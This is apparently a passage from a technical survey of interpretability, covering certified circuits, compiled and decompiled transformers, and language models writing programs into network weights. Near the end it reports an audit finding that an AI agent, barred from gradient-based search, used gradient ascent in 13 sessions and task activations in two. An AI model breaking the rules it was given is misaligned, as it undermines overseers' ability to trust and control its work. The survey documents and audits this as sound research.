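The bounds fall because a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, which means replacing each unexplained part with whatever value does the most damage. For example, setting the position-dependent part of the attention pattern to zero changed the models' accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%, so that part hardly matters in practice, but a proof still has to bound the harm it could do.

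Many small unexplained parts can together make a bound too weak to be useful. Suppose that the correct answer leads by 0.8, and that ten unexplained parts each shift this lead by some amount between −0.1 and 0.1. If the shifts were independent and evenly spread, they would erase the lead about once in 3.6 million cases. But if nothing is known about how they combine, a proof must allow for all ten lowering the lead by 0.1, a total of 1.0, so it fails. The bound gets even weaker when later parts of the network amplify earlier errors. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to using the method. Trained weights nearly always produce some unexplained errors, though a component written to compute with exact whole numbers can avoid them.

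*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to grade explanations from any source. The tightness of the bound measures how accurate an explanation is, and the length of the proof measures how simple it is. Both measures are needed because running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without explaining anything. A short proof with a tight bound is better evidence for an explanation than a high ablation score, since it leaves little room for errors to cancel out. But the proof is still only about the model's accuracy, so any other account of the model that justified the same calculation would receive the same grade.

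### Certifying what stands in for a language model

Exact verifiers cannot yet handle an entire large language model. Researchers who study large models also often trace circuits through a substitute for parts of the model, because single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder represents the residual stream as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and reconstructs the stream from them. A transcoder uses similar features to predict the output of an MLP layer. If the substitute does not match the model, a circuit traced through it describes the substitute rather than the model.

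Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify how closely such substitutes match five language models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For a transcoder T and a set H of activations entering the layer, the verifier has to prove that

‖MLP(h) − T(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H

where the left side is the largest difference in any single coordinate. To construct H, they reword a sentence in several ways, record the activations at one word, and take the smallest box that contains them all. A search for the worst point in the box gives a lower limit on the true maximum error, and the verifier gives an upper limit. In an early layer of Llama 3.2 1B, with one word replaced by a synonym, the median limits for a sparse autoencoder were 0.055 and 0.225. Each sentence took about 1.4 minutes per layer on a laptop.

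The box is the assumption that needs scrutiny, because it contains combinations of activations that no sentence may ever produce and can leave out the activations of a rewording that nobody tried. The paper opens with a request about how someone could "culture" a sample, where changing one word appears to replace the biology features with unrelated ones. According to the appendix, the biology features disappeared at a point that a search found inside the box, not at the recorded activations of the reworded sentence. The example therefore shows that the certificate would fail, but not that rewording the request would mislead anyone.

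In all five models, the match gets worse in later layers. Training the substitute using the verifier's bounds lowered the certified error for a sparse autoencoder in the middle of GPT-2 by about 90%. The median bound was then about 50, but a quarter of the sentences still had bounds above 870. Of the 20 features most active on the original sentence, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box. Some of this instability may be real, since GPT-2 itself changes its next-word prediction for 21% of single-word replacements.

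Certifying each layer separately does not certify the whole model. The certificates can be joined only if every possible output of one layer fits inside the box Ladner and Althoff used for the next. In the middle of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small. They also point out that even a closely matching substitute may have too few features to include one for the unsafe content an auditor is looking for.

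### The description is not part of the proof

A verifier could prove that the lookup table and the adder for one-digit sums both have zero error, and neither proof would involve a carry. Certifying the description would require proving that every interchange intervention over a stated range of inputs gives the output the described algorithm predicts. The certificate over replacement values also concerns swapped activations, but these lie outside the circuit and the output must stay nearly the same, so it tests the effect of what the circuit leaves out, not what the circuit's parts compute.

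| Certificate | What it guarantees | Largest case and cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input range (Hadad and colleagues) | The circuit's score for the correct class stays within δ of the model's on every image in small neighbourhoods | 72 filters, 50 minutes per circuit | Whether both choose the same class; larger changes to the image; other replacement values; what the circuit computes |
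| Replacement values (Hadad and colleagues) | The same bound on listed images, for all outside values that a range of inputs can produce | 72 filters, 90 minutes per circuit | Images not on the list; whether another circuit passes too; what the circuit computes |
| Dataset edits (Anani and colleagues) | The majority for or against each certified component survives r edits, with 99.9% confidence | GPT-2 small with 32,491 edges; 2.4 seconds per class on ResNet-101 | Whether the circuit matches the model; whether a new run would certify the same components; what the circuit computes |
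| Compact proof (Gross and colleagues) | The model's accuracy over all inputs is at least b | One-layer transformer, 2²¹ to 2⁴⁷ operations | What the unexplained parts do; whether a different explanation would give the same bound |
| Substitute for one layer (Ladner and Althoff) | The substitute's output stays within δ of its target everywhere in a box of activations | 2.6 billion parameters, one layer at a time; about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer | Errors that build up across layers; rewordings outside the box; whether the features' labels are right |

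## Checking explanations against networks whose program is known

Nobody knows the true mechanism of most trained networks, so researchers usually have to judge one imperfect test by another. If they compile a program into a network, they know the correct explanation in advance and can score a method on whether it finds that explanation. A method that does well on compiled networks may still fail on networks that learned from data, because the two kinds have very different internals.

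### From a program to heads and neurons

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the text. Elementwise operations compute a new value at a position from the values already there, much as MLP neurons do. Programs move information between positions as an attention head does, using "select" to mark the positions that each position reads from and "aggregate" to average a variable over the marked positions.

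The following program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the text "xacx", it gives these values:

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions averaged | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1 and 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 |
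| 4 | x | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1/2 |

The compiler represents the program as a graph and lists every value each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the text length are finite. It then turns each operation into an MLP or an attention head, assigns these to layers, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and fills in the weights. For this program, one MLP computes is_x and one attention head averages it. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for the answer. The model has two layers because the head takes is_x as input, and attention comes before the MLP in every layer. The attention in the first layer and the MLP in the second do nothing.

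A circuit search on this network should return the first MLP and the second attention head. However, Miller and colleagues found that the correct edges of a Tracr network can change with the type of ablation. The program also doesn't specify how the network carries out each step. When an MLP's inputs and outputs are categories rather than quantities, the compiler builds it as a lookup table, so an instruction to add two digits can become a table of sums.

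Most weights and activations in these networks are exactly zero, and no two variables share a dimension. A search method that kept every component with non-zero weights would do very well on them but be useless on a trained transformer, where almost no weight is zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but components that were entirely zero remain zero.

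### Training a network to keep a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train transformers to follow known circuits, so the weights come from gradient descent but the mechanism is still known. Of the benchmark's 86 models, 85 follow circuits from Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

In interchange intervention training, researchers assign each step of the program to a component of the new network. During training, they intervene on a component and on the matching step, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's. They never intervene on components that have no assigned step, so these can end up performing part of the computation.

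Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three nodes that output 3x + 2, x and −x. Every interchange intervention on the first node gives the predicted answer, so the network passes, although the other two nodes also respond to the input. Gupta and colleagues add a second penalty for this case:

Loss(y, N(x; V ← x′))

Here V is a component with no assigned step, y is the correct answer for x, and x′ is the input that supplies V's activations. In the example, copying the second node's output from a run on 4 into a run on 1 changes the answer from 5 to 8, so training penalises the network until it stops using that node. A node that always outputs the same number incurs no penalty, because copying its output changes nothing. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the unassigned components may start to vary on inputs outside the task.

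They trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of intervention always gave the right output on validation data. In a separate check, intervening on components outside the circuit had little effect in these models, but sometimes had large effects in models trained without the second penalty.

To see whether their networks resemble ordinary ones, Gupta and colleagues ran a circuit search called ACDC on three versions of 11 tasks: the Tracr network, their own network, and a transformer trained only to give correct answers. They ablated whatever the search rejected, at several levels of strictness, and recorded how accuracy changed. In this test, their networks behaved more like the ordinary transformers than the Tracr networks did. This makes them better test subjects, but it doesn't show that ordinary transformers contain the same kind of circuits. Each model also performs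 only one task, so it has little need to store many features in the same dimensions, which is one of the main difficulties in language models. In the indirect object model, each step occupies a whole layer, so researchers can't use the known circuit to check whether a method picks the right head within that layer.

The benchmark reveals differences between search methods that earlier comparisons could not. ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG came close to ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. These rankings may not hold for naturally trained models. In *MIB*, methods ranked differently on a model with a known circuit than on GPT-2, though the scores used for the two models measured different things.

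### Recovering a program from a trained transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, try to extract programs from small transformers trained in the usual way. They first rewrite the whole network in a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for every route that information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact if layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation. But for a model with four layers of four heads, the resulting program has 16,201,616 lines.

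They then remove lines that have little effect on the output and try to replace the remaining learned matrices with named operations, such as "attend where the key equals the query". For finding the most frequent letter in a string, this left a three-line program that averages the letters over the text so far, uses the frequencies as scores, and converts the scores to probabilities. The program for a one-layer model on the same task started at 56 lines and ended up equivalent to this one. For copying a string in which no token repeats, the program records which token came before each position. It then finds the earlier position that came right after the current token and outputs the token there.

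Huang and colleagues judge a program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the model at every position that counted in training. They accept a program if its match accuracy is at least 90%, and the recovered programs average about 95%. A single different token makes the whole input a miss, so the measure is stricter for long outputs.

Recovery worked mainly for models that could handle longer inputs than they were trained on. The models were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model handled the longer inputs, and the method recovered a program for all eight. It recovered none for the other three: repeated copying, parity and binary addition. The addition model got only half of the sums right within the training range, and none at the longest lengths. Among 17 formal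 languages, where the model has to predict which symbols may come next, 14 models generalised to longer inputs, and the method recovered programs from nine of those.

The five exceptions include models that were 100% accurate on strings as simple as "abab" repeated. Their behaviour depended on the non-linear part of layer normalisation, so the first step of the method did not apply. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program, though they think this is uncommon. For one of the five languages, theory suggests that no such program exists. They also tested six models that were nearly perfect within the training range but failed on longer inputs. When they required a match only on the shorter inputs, three of the models passed the layer-normalisation step, but the other three still had match accuracies near zero, so the method can fail to find a readable program even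 in a model that solves its task almost perfectly.

A recovered program is also harder to read than its short length suggests, because named operations replaced only 34% of the select steps, 30% of the final projections and 19% of the MLP steps. Readers have to interpret the remaining matrices and functions from their values. Because the programs' variables come from the model's own weights, there is more reason to trust them as descriptions of the model than code that merely gives the same answers. However, the method refits some MLPs, and the 90% threshold applies only to outputs.

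Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure on ten copies of each model, trained from different random seeds. On the task of finding the most frequent letter, the ten models gave seven pruned graphs but only one program, because the program does not record which head or layer performs a step. On sorting, all ten had the same graph but gave two programs. Here too, the models that generalised to longer inputs were not always the ones that could be decompiled. On one copying task, all ten models generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On another task, two could be decompiled although none met the 90% standard for generalising.

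### Code that imitates attention heads

Full language models are far too complicated for this kind of translation, so Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, describe them one attention head at a time. They record which tokens a head attends to on a set of simple stories and show a summary to another language model, which writes a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. If A is the real attention matrix and Â the predicted one, the score is their overlap:

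IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

The score is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with nothing in common. With a library of fewer than 1,000 functions, the median overlap reached 70% in the best case. The paper reports average overlaps of 69% for GPT-2 and 74% for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in the main text, but 61% and 67% in the appendix.

These scores come from choosing the best function in the library for each head. That function was written for a different head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. Each head's own function scored only 46% on average in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. Many heads may follow the same few patterns, but the result also suggests that the functions don't closely describe the heads they were written for.

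A function can have a high overlap with a head's attention pattern and still miss the part that affects the output. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token and 5% on each of two others. A function that puts all its attention on the first token has an overlap of 0.9/1.1, or 82%, even if the head affects the output only through the other two tokens.

Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the models' real attention patterns with the functions, starting with the best matches. With 25% of heads replaced, perplexity rose by 16% on average in the best case. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this is about 0.15 nats of extra loss per token. They measured it on the kind of stories they had used to write the functions. Functions from the wrong category raised perplexity by over 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

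Deleting the heads is a more useful comparison, because a wrong pattern can mislead the model. In GPT-2 and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, replacing heads with the functions did less damage than deleting them at every level tested, so the functions captured something the models use. In TinyLlama, the two did the same damage until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues think that many of the first heads replaced are attention sinks, which attend almost entirely to the first token and contribute little. On question-answering tests, replacing and deleting heads had nearly the same effect until about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama had been replaced or deleted. The finding that models keep their scores with 30% to 40% of heads replaced is therefore weak evidence that the functions explain those heads.

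Even a function that perfectly imitated a head's attention pattern would leave much of the head unexplained. The pattern determines which positions the head copies from, but not what it copies, and the modified model still uses its original weights for the copying. The functions also compute the pattern from the text, whereas a real head computes it from what earlier layers have written into the residual stream. A function can therefore predict the pattern in ordinary use without describing how the model produces it. For example, if an experimenter reverses the signal that directs the name movers in the indirect object circuit away from "John", a real name mover should shift its attention towards "John", but a function that takes only the text as input will still select "Mary".

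### Reading a written network back into code

Recovery can be much more complete when the network was built from a design. In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of small networks in a single reply, without running code or training anything. They also reported a mathematics gain from editing a Qwen model, which others dispute. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the MIT work at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Their work included a network that plays a small version of Breakout, a game in which the player breaks bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle.

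Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra itself, were given the weights of one of Astra's Breakout networks, and each was asked to turn the network into Python. They had the game's rules and source code and could analyse the weights with code, but they were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According to both programs, two units track which way the ball is moving and four predict the column where it will land. The network ignores the bricks, and its second layer moves the paddle towards the predicted column.

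A competent model could write a decent Breakout program without looking at the weights, so the match needs further support. Goworek and colleagues report that the two models also decompiled networks that played badly, including one that scored 1 point against about 500 for Astra's, and reproduced their mistakes exactly. The models also succeeded with Astra's network when they were not told what the game was. The account of what each unit does agrees with the notes Astra gave when it wrote the network, but Astra also contributed to that account, so the two are not fully independent. The work was done in a three-day sprint. Nothing technically prevented the models from breaking the rules, but another AI agent checked afterwards and found that they had not.

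These networks are unusually easy to read. In the two that played well, only 4% and 6% of the weights were non-zero, and those weights were large, up to 1,000 in Astra's network, which makes its units act as switches. A network trained to play the same game used nearly all of its weights, with a typical size of 0.08. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and gave Astra the weights, it recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules. In a game of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found all nine holes but incorrectly described the player as hitting a mole by stepping on it. Astra had no tools in this experiment, so the comparison with the Breakout result isn't fair, but the experiment provides no evidence that exact decompilation extends to trained networks.

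Written networks also cover only some of the tasks that people want explained. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no short program to translate. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. A simple baseline that compares each image with the average image of each digit scored 82.0%, and a trained network of the same shape scored 96.7%. The comparison favours the baseline and the trained network, because they were built from the images and Astra had not seen any of them. Still, the result suggests that networks written this way can't yet provide known mechanisms for tasks like vision, where explanations of trained networks are hardest to check.

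### Programs in network form

Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, found the same pattern in a larger study of 20 unpublished families of puzzle games. Language models read each game's source code and wrote networks to play unseen levels. When the four strongest models could design their own architecture, their networks solved 68% to 90% of the test episodes, while Python programs by the same models solved 97% to 100%. Of the networks' parameters, 93% were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls these networks programs in network form. His rules forbade training and searching for weights, which favours such designs.

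Lehmann also compared written and trained weights in one fixed architecture. A network trained on every level, including the test levels, solved 90% of the test episodes, while Astra's written networks solved 56%. But when he shuffled the colours on the screen, the trained network fell to 26% and the written networks' score didn't drop. This may be because the first layers of the written networks mostly apply the same detector to many colours, while those of the trained networks have different weights for every colour. A method that finds the mechanism of one kind of network could easily miss the mechanism of the other, even though both have the same architecture and play the same game.

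Training also seldom finds the kind of solution that the language models write. When Lehmann kept Astra's architectures but trained the weights from a standard starting point, the networks solved 1% of episodes, compared with 89% for the written weights. The written weights are fragile. In the fixed architecture, random noise one ten-millionth the size of a typical weight cut success from 51% to 31%, mostly by disturbing the exact zeros.

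A compiler such as Tracr guarantees that the weights carry out the program, but a language model that writes weights does not, so its description of the network also needs checking. Lehmann checked the descriptions of five strong networks by predicting in writing what should happen when he ablated the named components, then running the ablations. For example, certain channels were described as performing a flood fill, which spreads a mark across connected cells, and zeroing them reduced success from 97% to 0%. Of the 17 predictions, 14 were right, although ablations alone cannot confirm what the named components compute.

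## How a program is written into a model's weights

A network written only to play a game can represent the board however its author likes, but a component added to a language model is more constrained. It must read digits or names from activations that training produced, compute in the host model's number format, and leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. Meeting these constraints is usually harder than writing the program itself (column addition, for example).

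### Threshold units and number precision

Much of the arithmetic in these components relies on the threshold unit that LM² uses:

[z ≥ θ] = relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ)

With θ = 3, the unit gives 3 − 2 = 1 for z = 5 and 0 − 0 = 0 for z = 2. Above the threshold, the two terms grow at the same rate, so their difference stays 1. Combinations of these units give other tests. For example, [z ≥ 9] − [z ≥ 10] is 1 only when z is 9.

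The unit is exact only for whole numbers (z = 2.5 gives 0.5), and only if the hardware stores both terms without rounding them. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. It can hold every whole number from −256 to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512. If z exceeds its threshold by 256, the first term should be 257, but bfloat16 rounds it to 256. The unit then outputs 256 − 256 = 0 instead of 1.

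A mirrored version of the unit, which tests whether z is below θ, allows z a wider range. Let ℓ and u be the smallest and largest values z can take. The ordinary unit needs u − θ + 1 to be at most 256, and the mirrored one needs θ − ℓ to be at most 256. These two quantities add up to u − ℓ + 1, so at least one version works whenever u − ℓ is at most 511. Trained networks easily exceed this limit. For example, a neuron that adds 1,000 inputs of 0 or 1, each with a weight of 1 or −1, has a range of 1,000. A compiler can split such a sum into smaller pieces, but it must then add circuitry to carry between them.

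### A story generator compiled into a chat model

Chawla and Dhiman avoid the extra circuitry by training a network that already stays within the limit. It predicts the next character of a children's story from the last 16 characters and eight memory lookups. Every hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1. Each neuron in the first layer adds 24 table entries between −7 and 7, so its sum has a range of at most 2 × 7 × 24 = 336. In the next two layers, every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and each neuron has at most 500 non-zero weights, so its sum has a range of at most 500. During training, the network predicts with the rounded weights, but the updates are applied to unrounded copies. Training took 73 minutes on one graphics processor.

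The memory lookups make up for the short window. Each one takes the latest few characters and finds which character followed them the previous time they occurred in the story. A lookup table has only 2,048 slots, so one context can overwrite another. In short trial runs, eight lookups still reduced the prediction loss from 1.379 to 1.274 bits per character.

Chawla and Dhiman export the trained network as a program that uses only whole numbers, with one threshold for each hidden neuron. They call the compiled version exact if it produces the same characters as this program. An exact version is therefore a correct copy of a network that learned its task from data.

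The compiler turns each hidden layer into one MLP stage of the new model. To choose a character, the circuit compares the scores of all 2,016 pairs among the 64 possible characters and picks the one that wins all its comparisons, with ties going to the character listed first. These comparisons are exact because the design limits every score to between −128 and 128. The circuit also had to include the usual randomness in text generation, because when the network always chose the top-scoring character, 64% of 16-character stretches in its samples repeated an earlier one. Adding a fixed table of perturbations to the scores reduced this to 4%. The table starts again every 128 characters, so the same input always produces the same story.

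Chawla and Dhiman place the circuit's 40 layers before the 24 layers of the host model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They add 8,192 tokens to the vocabulary, one for each combination of a character and a position counter from 0 to 127. On ordinary text, every part of the circuit outputs zero. On a character token, the circuit writes a code for the next character and sets a flag that stops the host's own layers from adding to the residual stream. The host's output matrix then converts the code into the next character token. However, the host's attention layers still store keys for the story's character tokens, and these may affect what the host writes afterwards.

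A separate program determines when to start the circuit. It prompts the host with a yes-or-no question about whether a message requests a story, then compares the host's scores for "yes" and "no". This method classified 56 of 60 messages correctly. The errors included a request for a limerick and a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower. Once started, the circuit matched the whole-number program in runs of 300 characters, both alone and after a conversation. The arithmetic is a reason to expect the same on other inputs, though Chawla and Dhiman say their checks do not verify every possible sequence.

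### Running a processor inside the host

Divyansh Agrawal's *QwenPU*, whose compiler Chawla and Dhiman build on, takes a more general approach. It places a processor in extra layers of a Qwen3.5 model, and the processor runs a story model called stories260K as an ordinary program. Chawla and Dhiman estimate that each token the host generates advances the processor by about six of the story model's weight operations. One story token takes about 53,000 host tokens and averages 2.11 characters, or about 25,000 host tokens per character. LM² performs all 1.26 million weight operations needed for a character in one host token.

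| | QwenPU | LM² on the small host | LM² on the larger host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Host tokens per character | about 25,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of the model file | 26.7 GB | 18.1 GB | about 56 GB |
| Loss in bits per character (lower is better) | 0.894 | 1.145 | 1.132 |

The gap between 0.894 and 1.145 means that stories260K gives the right next character about 19% more probability on average (a geometric mean). The real gap may be smaller, because Chawla and Dhiman measured stories260K at full precision, while QwenPU runs it with weights rounded to four bits. The token count also doesn't translate directly into speed, because the two systems have different hosts and widths. LM² needs a lot of storage, since the small host's weights alone would take about 1.6 GB in bfloat16. QwenPU can run any program that fits in its memory, whereas LM² needs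 a network trained to fit the circuit.

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a similar machine without a pretrained host. Tzamos and others at the company Percepta put a WebAssembly interpreter into a seven-layer transformer. WebAssembly is a simple instruction set into which programmers can translate C code. To add 3 and 5, the model writes tokens that put each number on a stack, replace them with 8 and output the result. Every step of the program therefore appears in the generated text. Percepta's blog, *Field Notes* (2026), advertises a computer that can run arbitrary C programs for millions of steps.

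The model needs a way to retrieve whatever it last stored at memory index i. Tzamos gives each stored index j the two-number key (2j, −j²) and looks up i with the query (i, 1). The attention score is then

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is highest when j equals i. For i = 3, the indices 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8, and the head takes only the value with the highest score. Because the keys have just two dimensions, software can find the highest score without checking every earlier token, which keeps long programs fast.

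Numerical precision limits this method as well. The correct index always scores exactly 1 more than its neighbours, while the scores grow with the square of the index. At index 17 the correct score is 289, which bfloat16 rounds to 288, the score of both neighbours. In 32-bit numbers, ties begin at indices of around 4,100, so a larger memory needs higher precision or another way of comparing keys.

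Tzamos writes that the prototype "learns" its interpreter, but he also describes machinery that generates the weights by compilation. @austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, points out that Percepta's post came without code or weights, and reports a rebuild by an AI system working with a software architect. Their compiled version has 12 instructions and 964 parameters, and it matched an ordinary interpreter token for token on every test program. A model they trained to do the same job learned to fetch the two numbers from the stack but not to add them reliably. The rebuild supports the idea of compiling an interpreter into weights at a small scale, but not Percepta's claims about large C programs. Neither project had to connect its interpreter to a model that already does something else.

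### An agent that writes inside existing layers

Rivadeneira Quintero keeps the host's number of layers unchanged, because the agent adds its gated heads and neurons, in groups, to existing layers. In simplified form, a layer that turned the residual stream h into h + B(h) now produces

h + B(h) + Σ g_k(h) · u_k(h)

Here B is the layer's original computation, u_k is the output of the k-th new group and g_k is its gate. The gates are built from relu or step functions because these can be exactly zero. Suppose an entry x of the residual stream is near 1 when the trigger is present and near 0 otherwise. The gate relu(2x − 1) is 1 at x = 1 and exactly 0 for every x up to 0.5, so a little noise in x doesn't open the gate when the trigger is absent. Of the 9,247 groups in the official components, 9,211 have a gate.

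One early component had a gate that opened at every newline, which broke another component in the same model. Rivadeneira Quintero then decided that a component could join others only if it changed none of their predictions on practice problems.

The agent's sums can exceed 256 because the host runs in 32-bit numbers and the groups that need exact arithmetic run in 64-bit numbers, which hold every whole number up to about nine quadrillion. The results are rounded once, when they enter the residual stream. However, the model needs its own layer code to run, whereas LM² uses only layer types that the host already has. The layer code contains no task-specific steps, so what a component computes still depends on its weights. The results may also depend on the hardware. All five multiplication components for Qwen solved one 20-digit problem on the type of GPU used for the tests, but on a laptop,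 three of the five gave the unmodified model's wrong answer, as would happen if their gates stayed closed.

The agent can read and analyse the host's weights without limit, but it may run the model only 50 times per session. Each run can process up to 512 prompts or collect activations for up to 1,024 texts. The agent designs a circuit in Python, simulates it, writes it into the model, tests it on practice problems and either keeps or reverts the change. For addition, the software blocks the agent from running problems with numbers longer than 12 digits, but the agent may use a run to learn the circuit's accuracy at each length on hidden problems. In one session, accuracy was 14% at 20 digits and 0% at 24, and the agent revised its circuit. The agent never saw the hidden problems, but its scores on them could influence its design.

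The agent also works from a manual that Rivadeneira Quintero finalizes before the official sessions. The manual collects lessons from earlier attempts, such as how to read numbers by their position in the prompt and how to build a gate that closes completely. For multiplication, object tracking and the liar puzzles, it includes designs that had already worked, so these sessions mostly test whether the agent can turn a known design into weights. For two other tasks, the manual specifies only what to compute. One of these is to decide whether a series of moves and turns ends where it began. One agent's component parses each instruction, tracks the direction the walker is facing, and answers "Yes" only if the displacements sum to zero.

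### One addition circuit, step by step

The component with 330 neurons and 90 heads took the agent ten passes. It works on prompts such as "What is 367 + 238? Reply with only the final number." It acts only at the word "assistant", which marks the start of the answer, and at the positions where the model writes the digits.

A head first checks that "Reply" appears at the expected distance before "assistant". If it does, other heads measure n, the length of the numbers being added, which is 3 here. The circuit needs n because the distance to each digit depends on it. If each digit is one token and the answer also has n digits, the distance in tokens back to the matching digit is n plus a constant for the second number and 2n plus another constant for the first. An extra leading digit in the answer shifts both distances by one.

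The circuit uses n through Qwen's position codes. The model rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position before a head compares them, so the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens. The circuit stores n as a rotation, which heads in the next layer add to their queries. This makes them attend to tokens the right distance back for numbers of that length. For the first digit of the answer, they retrieve 3 and 2.

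The circuit also needs the carry from columns whose answers the model has not yet written. Two more layers therefore determine, for each column in a window to the right, whether it generates a carry (g = 1) or passes one on (p = 1). Counting columns from the current one towards the right, the standard formula for the incoming carry is

c = g₁ + p₁g₂ + p₁p₂g₃ + …

At most one term can be 1, because no column both generates a carry and passes one on. For the hundreds in 367 + 238, the tens sum to 6 + 3 = 9 and the units to 7 + 8 = 15, so g₁ = 0, p₁ = 1 and g₂ = 1, and the carry is 1. The component's last layer then raises the score of (3 + 2 + 1) mod 10 = 6. At the next two positions, the same steps give (6 + 3 + 1) mod 10 = 0 and (7 + 8) mod 10 = 5, which completes the correct answer, 605. The formula works for any number of digits, as long as the window is wide enough.

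Rivadeneira Quintero points out that the tests on numbers longer than 12 digits therefore check whether the heads still find the right digits at distances where the agent could not run the model, not whether the arithmetic is right. The other nine addition sessions reached the same accuracy with quite different circuits, ranging from 248 to 6,358 neurons and from 55 to 189 heads.

The host can also learn the connection to an exact component. *A Tool in the Forward Pass* (Granitzer and colleagues, 2026), cited by Rivadeneira Quintero, describes a "tape module" added to Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. The module's weights stay frozen, while training sets the parts that write to it, read from it and open its gate. The combined model solved all 750 public object-tracking puzzles. Learning the connection saves the designer from working out how the host represents names and objects, but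 the frozen module can't correct errors in what the trained parts write to it.

### How the agent computed the weights

The agent's manual forbids setting weights with gradients or numerical optimisers. It allows direct calculations, such as averaging the host's activations for each digit to find out how the host represents it. To check whether the agent had followed these rules in its sessions, Rivadeneira Quintero had a separate AI agent trace every weight in the 55 finished components back to the code that produced it. He had fixed the criterion before anyone opened the session files.

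In 27 sessions, the agent used only direct calculations. In seven, it tried a numerical search and discarded the result. In the other 21, some numbers in the final weights came from a small search, including the sizes of position codes and the directions in which a component pushes the model's output. In 13 of those 21, the agent used a form of gradient ascent, which broke the rule as written. Rivadeneira Quintero counted all 55 sessions anyway.

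The audit found that none of the searches used the answers to task examples. Most optimised over position codes, the vocabulary or unrelated text. In two sessions, though, the agent used activations from task prompts to choose a direction that made one of the host's heads attend to the right place. Rivadeneira Quintero excluded the two resulting components from the models that combine several tasks. The searches do not seem to explain the high scores. On tasks other than addition, 20 of 21 components made without a search were perfect on the hidden validation problems, compared with 18 of 19 whose weights came partly from a search.

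The audit led him to narrow his claim about the object-tracking result. He had fixed in advance a sentence saying that the method worked "without gradients or training data". Before collecting the final test results, he changed it to say that the method used no backpropagation through the network and fitted no weight to the answers of task examples.

The difference also matters for explaining the circuit. A directly calculated weight has a formula that explains its value, while for a searched weight we have only the goal that the search was optimising. Even a complete record of the calculations does not establish that the finished component works as the agent describes. Rivadeneira Quintero, who doesn't call his components compiled, leaves it to future work to read the circuits back from their weights and compare them with the agents' reports.

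## Telling a new capability from a change in how answers are given

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, the blog post that reported the Breakout networks. In another experiment in the post, GPT-6 Astra edited 131,072 of the roughly 800 million weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B (0.016%), and the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The increase may not reflect new mathematical ability, because before the edit the model usually repeated itself until it reached its length limit, and the edit made this much less common.

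### The Qwen mathematics edit

According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the post, Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model on practice problems in up to 50 rounds. In an initial batch of 96 answers, 85 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced repetition in the answers to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream, and changed some of the MLPs' weights to weaken that direction.

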